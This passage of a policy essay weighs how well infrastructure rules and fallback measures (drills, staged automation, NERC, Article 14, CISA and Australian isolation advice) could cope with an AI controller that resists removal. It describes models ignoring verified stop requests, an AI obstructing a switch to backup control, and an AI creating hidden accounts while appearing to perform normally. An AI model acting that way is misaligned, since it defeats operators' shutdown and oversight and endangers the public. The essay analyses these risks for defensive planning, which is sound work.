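The usual reply is that drills and staged automation can deal with both problems. Drills maintain operators' skills and show how long switching to manual control takes. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), CISA's lead for control-system security says that CI Fortify is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. The article describes operators rehearsing for an attack that destroys their ability to monitor and control equipment remotely.

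In staged automation, control passes from the AI first to simple, fixed controls and then to people. In the tank, a float switch and a built-in limit on the set point could prevent an overflow while a crew was on its way. On the grid, automatic equipment could hold the voltage steady for the seconds before people can react. People would then take over a process that was still stable.

This reply is convincing for equipment that simple controls can keep safe for a while. The Polish wind and solar farms kept running on such controls after losing their outside connections. The reply is less convincing where the process is so complex that only the AI can run it well, because the simple controls might have to reduce the service or shut it down. These controls also have to be out of the AI's reach. Drills can help correct a fallback that is physically too weak, like the 737 MAX hand wheel that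 pilots could barely turn, only if staff practice under bad conditions.

Neither drills nor staged automation is enough alone, because a well-trained crew cannot react within seconds and simple controls usually cannot run a damaged system for three months. A utility that wanted both would have to pay for field staff and older controls it would rarely use. Of the five rules, only NERC's requires a regular drill of any kind.

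### Which rules allow for an AI that resists

NERC's standard works best when a control center has stopped working, for example after a fire. It requires attention to cyber security, but its two-hour deadline is for getting the backup running, not for removing whatever disabled the main center. An AI with access to both centers could interfere with the switch to the backup or wait until it was over.

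Article 14 also relies largely on the AI halting when someone tells it to. A provider could meet the requirement with a physical switch that works regardless of what the AI does, but the text also seems to allow a software command that the AI has to process. In the shutdown experiments, some models continued after a verified request to stop. For an agent in a water plant, the physical switch would be much safer, provided another control took over the equipment.

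CISA's guidance on AI treats the AI mainly as a tool that may fail or that attackers may manipulate. Its threshold for switching back to ordinary automation would catch an AI whose performance declined, but not one that kept the water at the right level while creating accounts for itself. The advice to send data out of the plant without giving the AI a way in works better because it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

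SB 53 does allow for a model that escapes control, but it requires a report, not a means of removal.

CI Fortify is the only one of the five designed to counter deliberate attackers, specifically hostile states and criminals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI only as a tool that makes such attackers more capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should plan for a crisis in which they cannot trust their vendors, internet or telephone services and attackers are already inside the OT network. The Australian agency also wants operators to be able to rebuild when they have little confidence that they have removed an intruder. OpenAI's first clean-up in July 2026 failed in this kind of situation, although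 the company did not know it at the time.

The isolation guidance is the most useful against an AI that resists removal, although it covers AI control the least. Its main weakness is that it concentrates on cutting outside connections, while manufacturers are starting to put AI inside the equipment that operators would be trying to protect. A utility could find out how much this matters in its next isolation test. Beforehand, one employee would change a set point and create an extra account, as an AI might have done, and the others would have to find both before reconnecting the plant.
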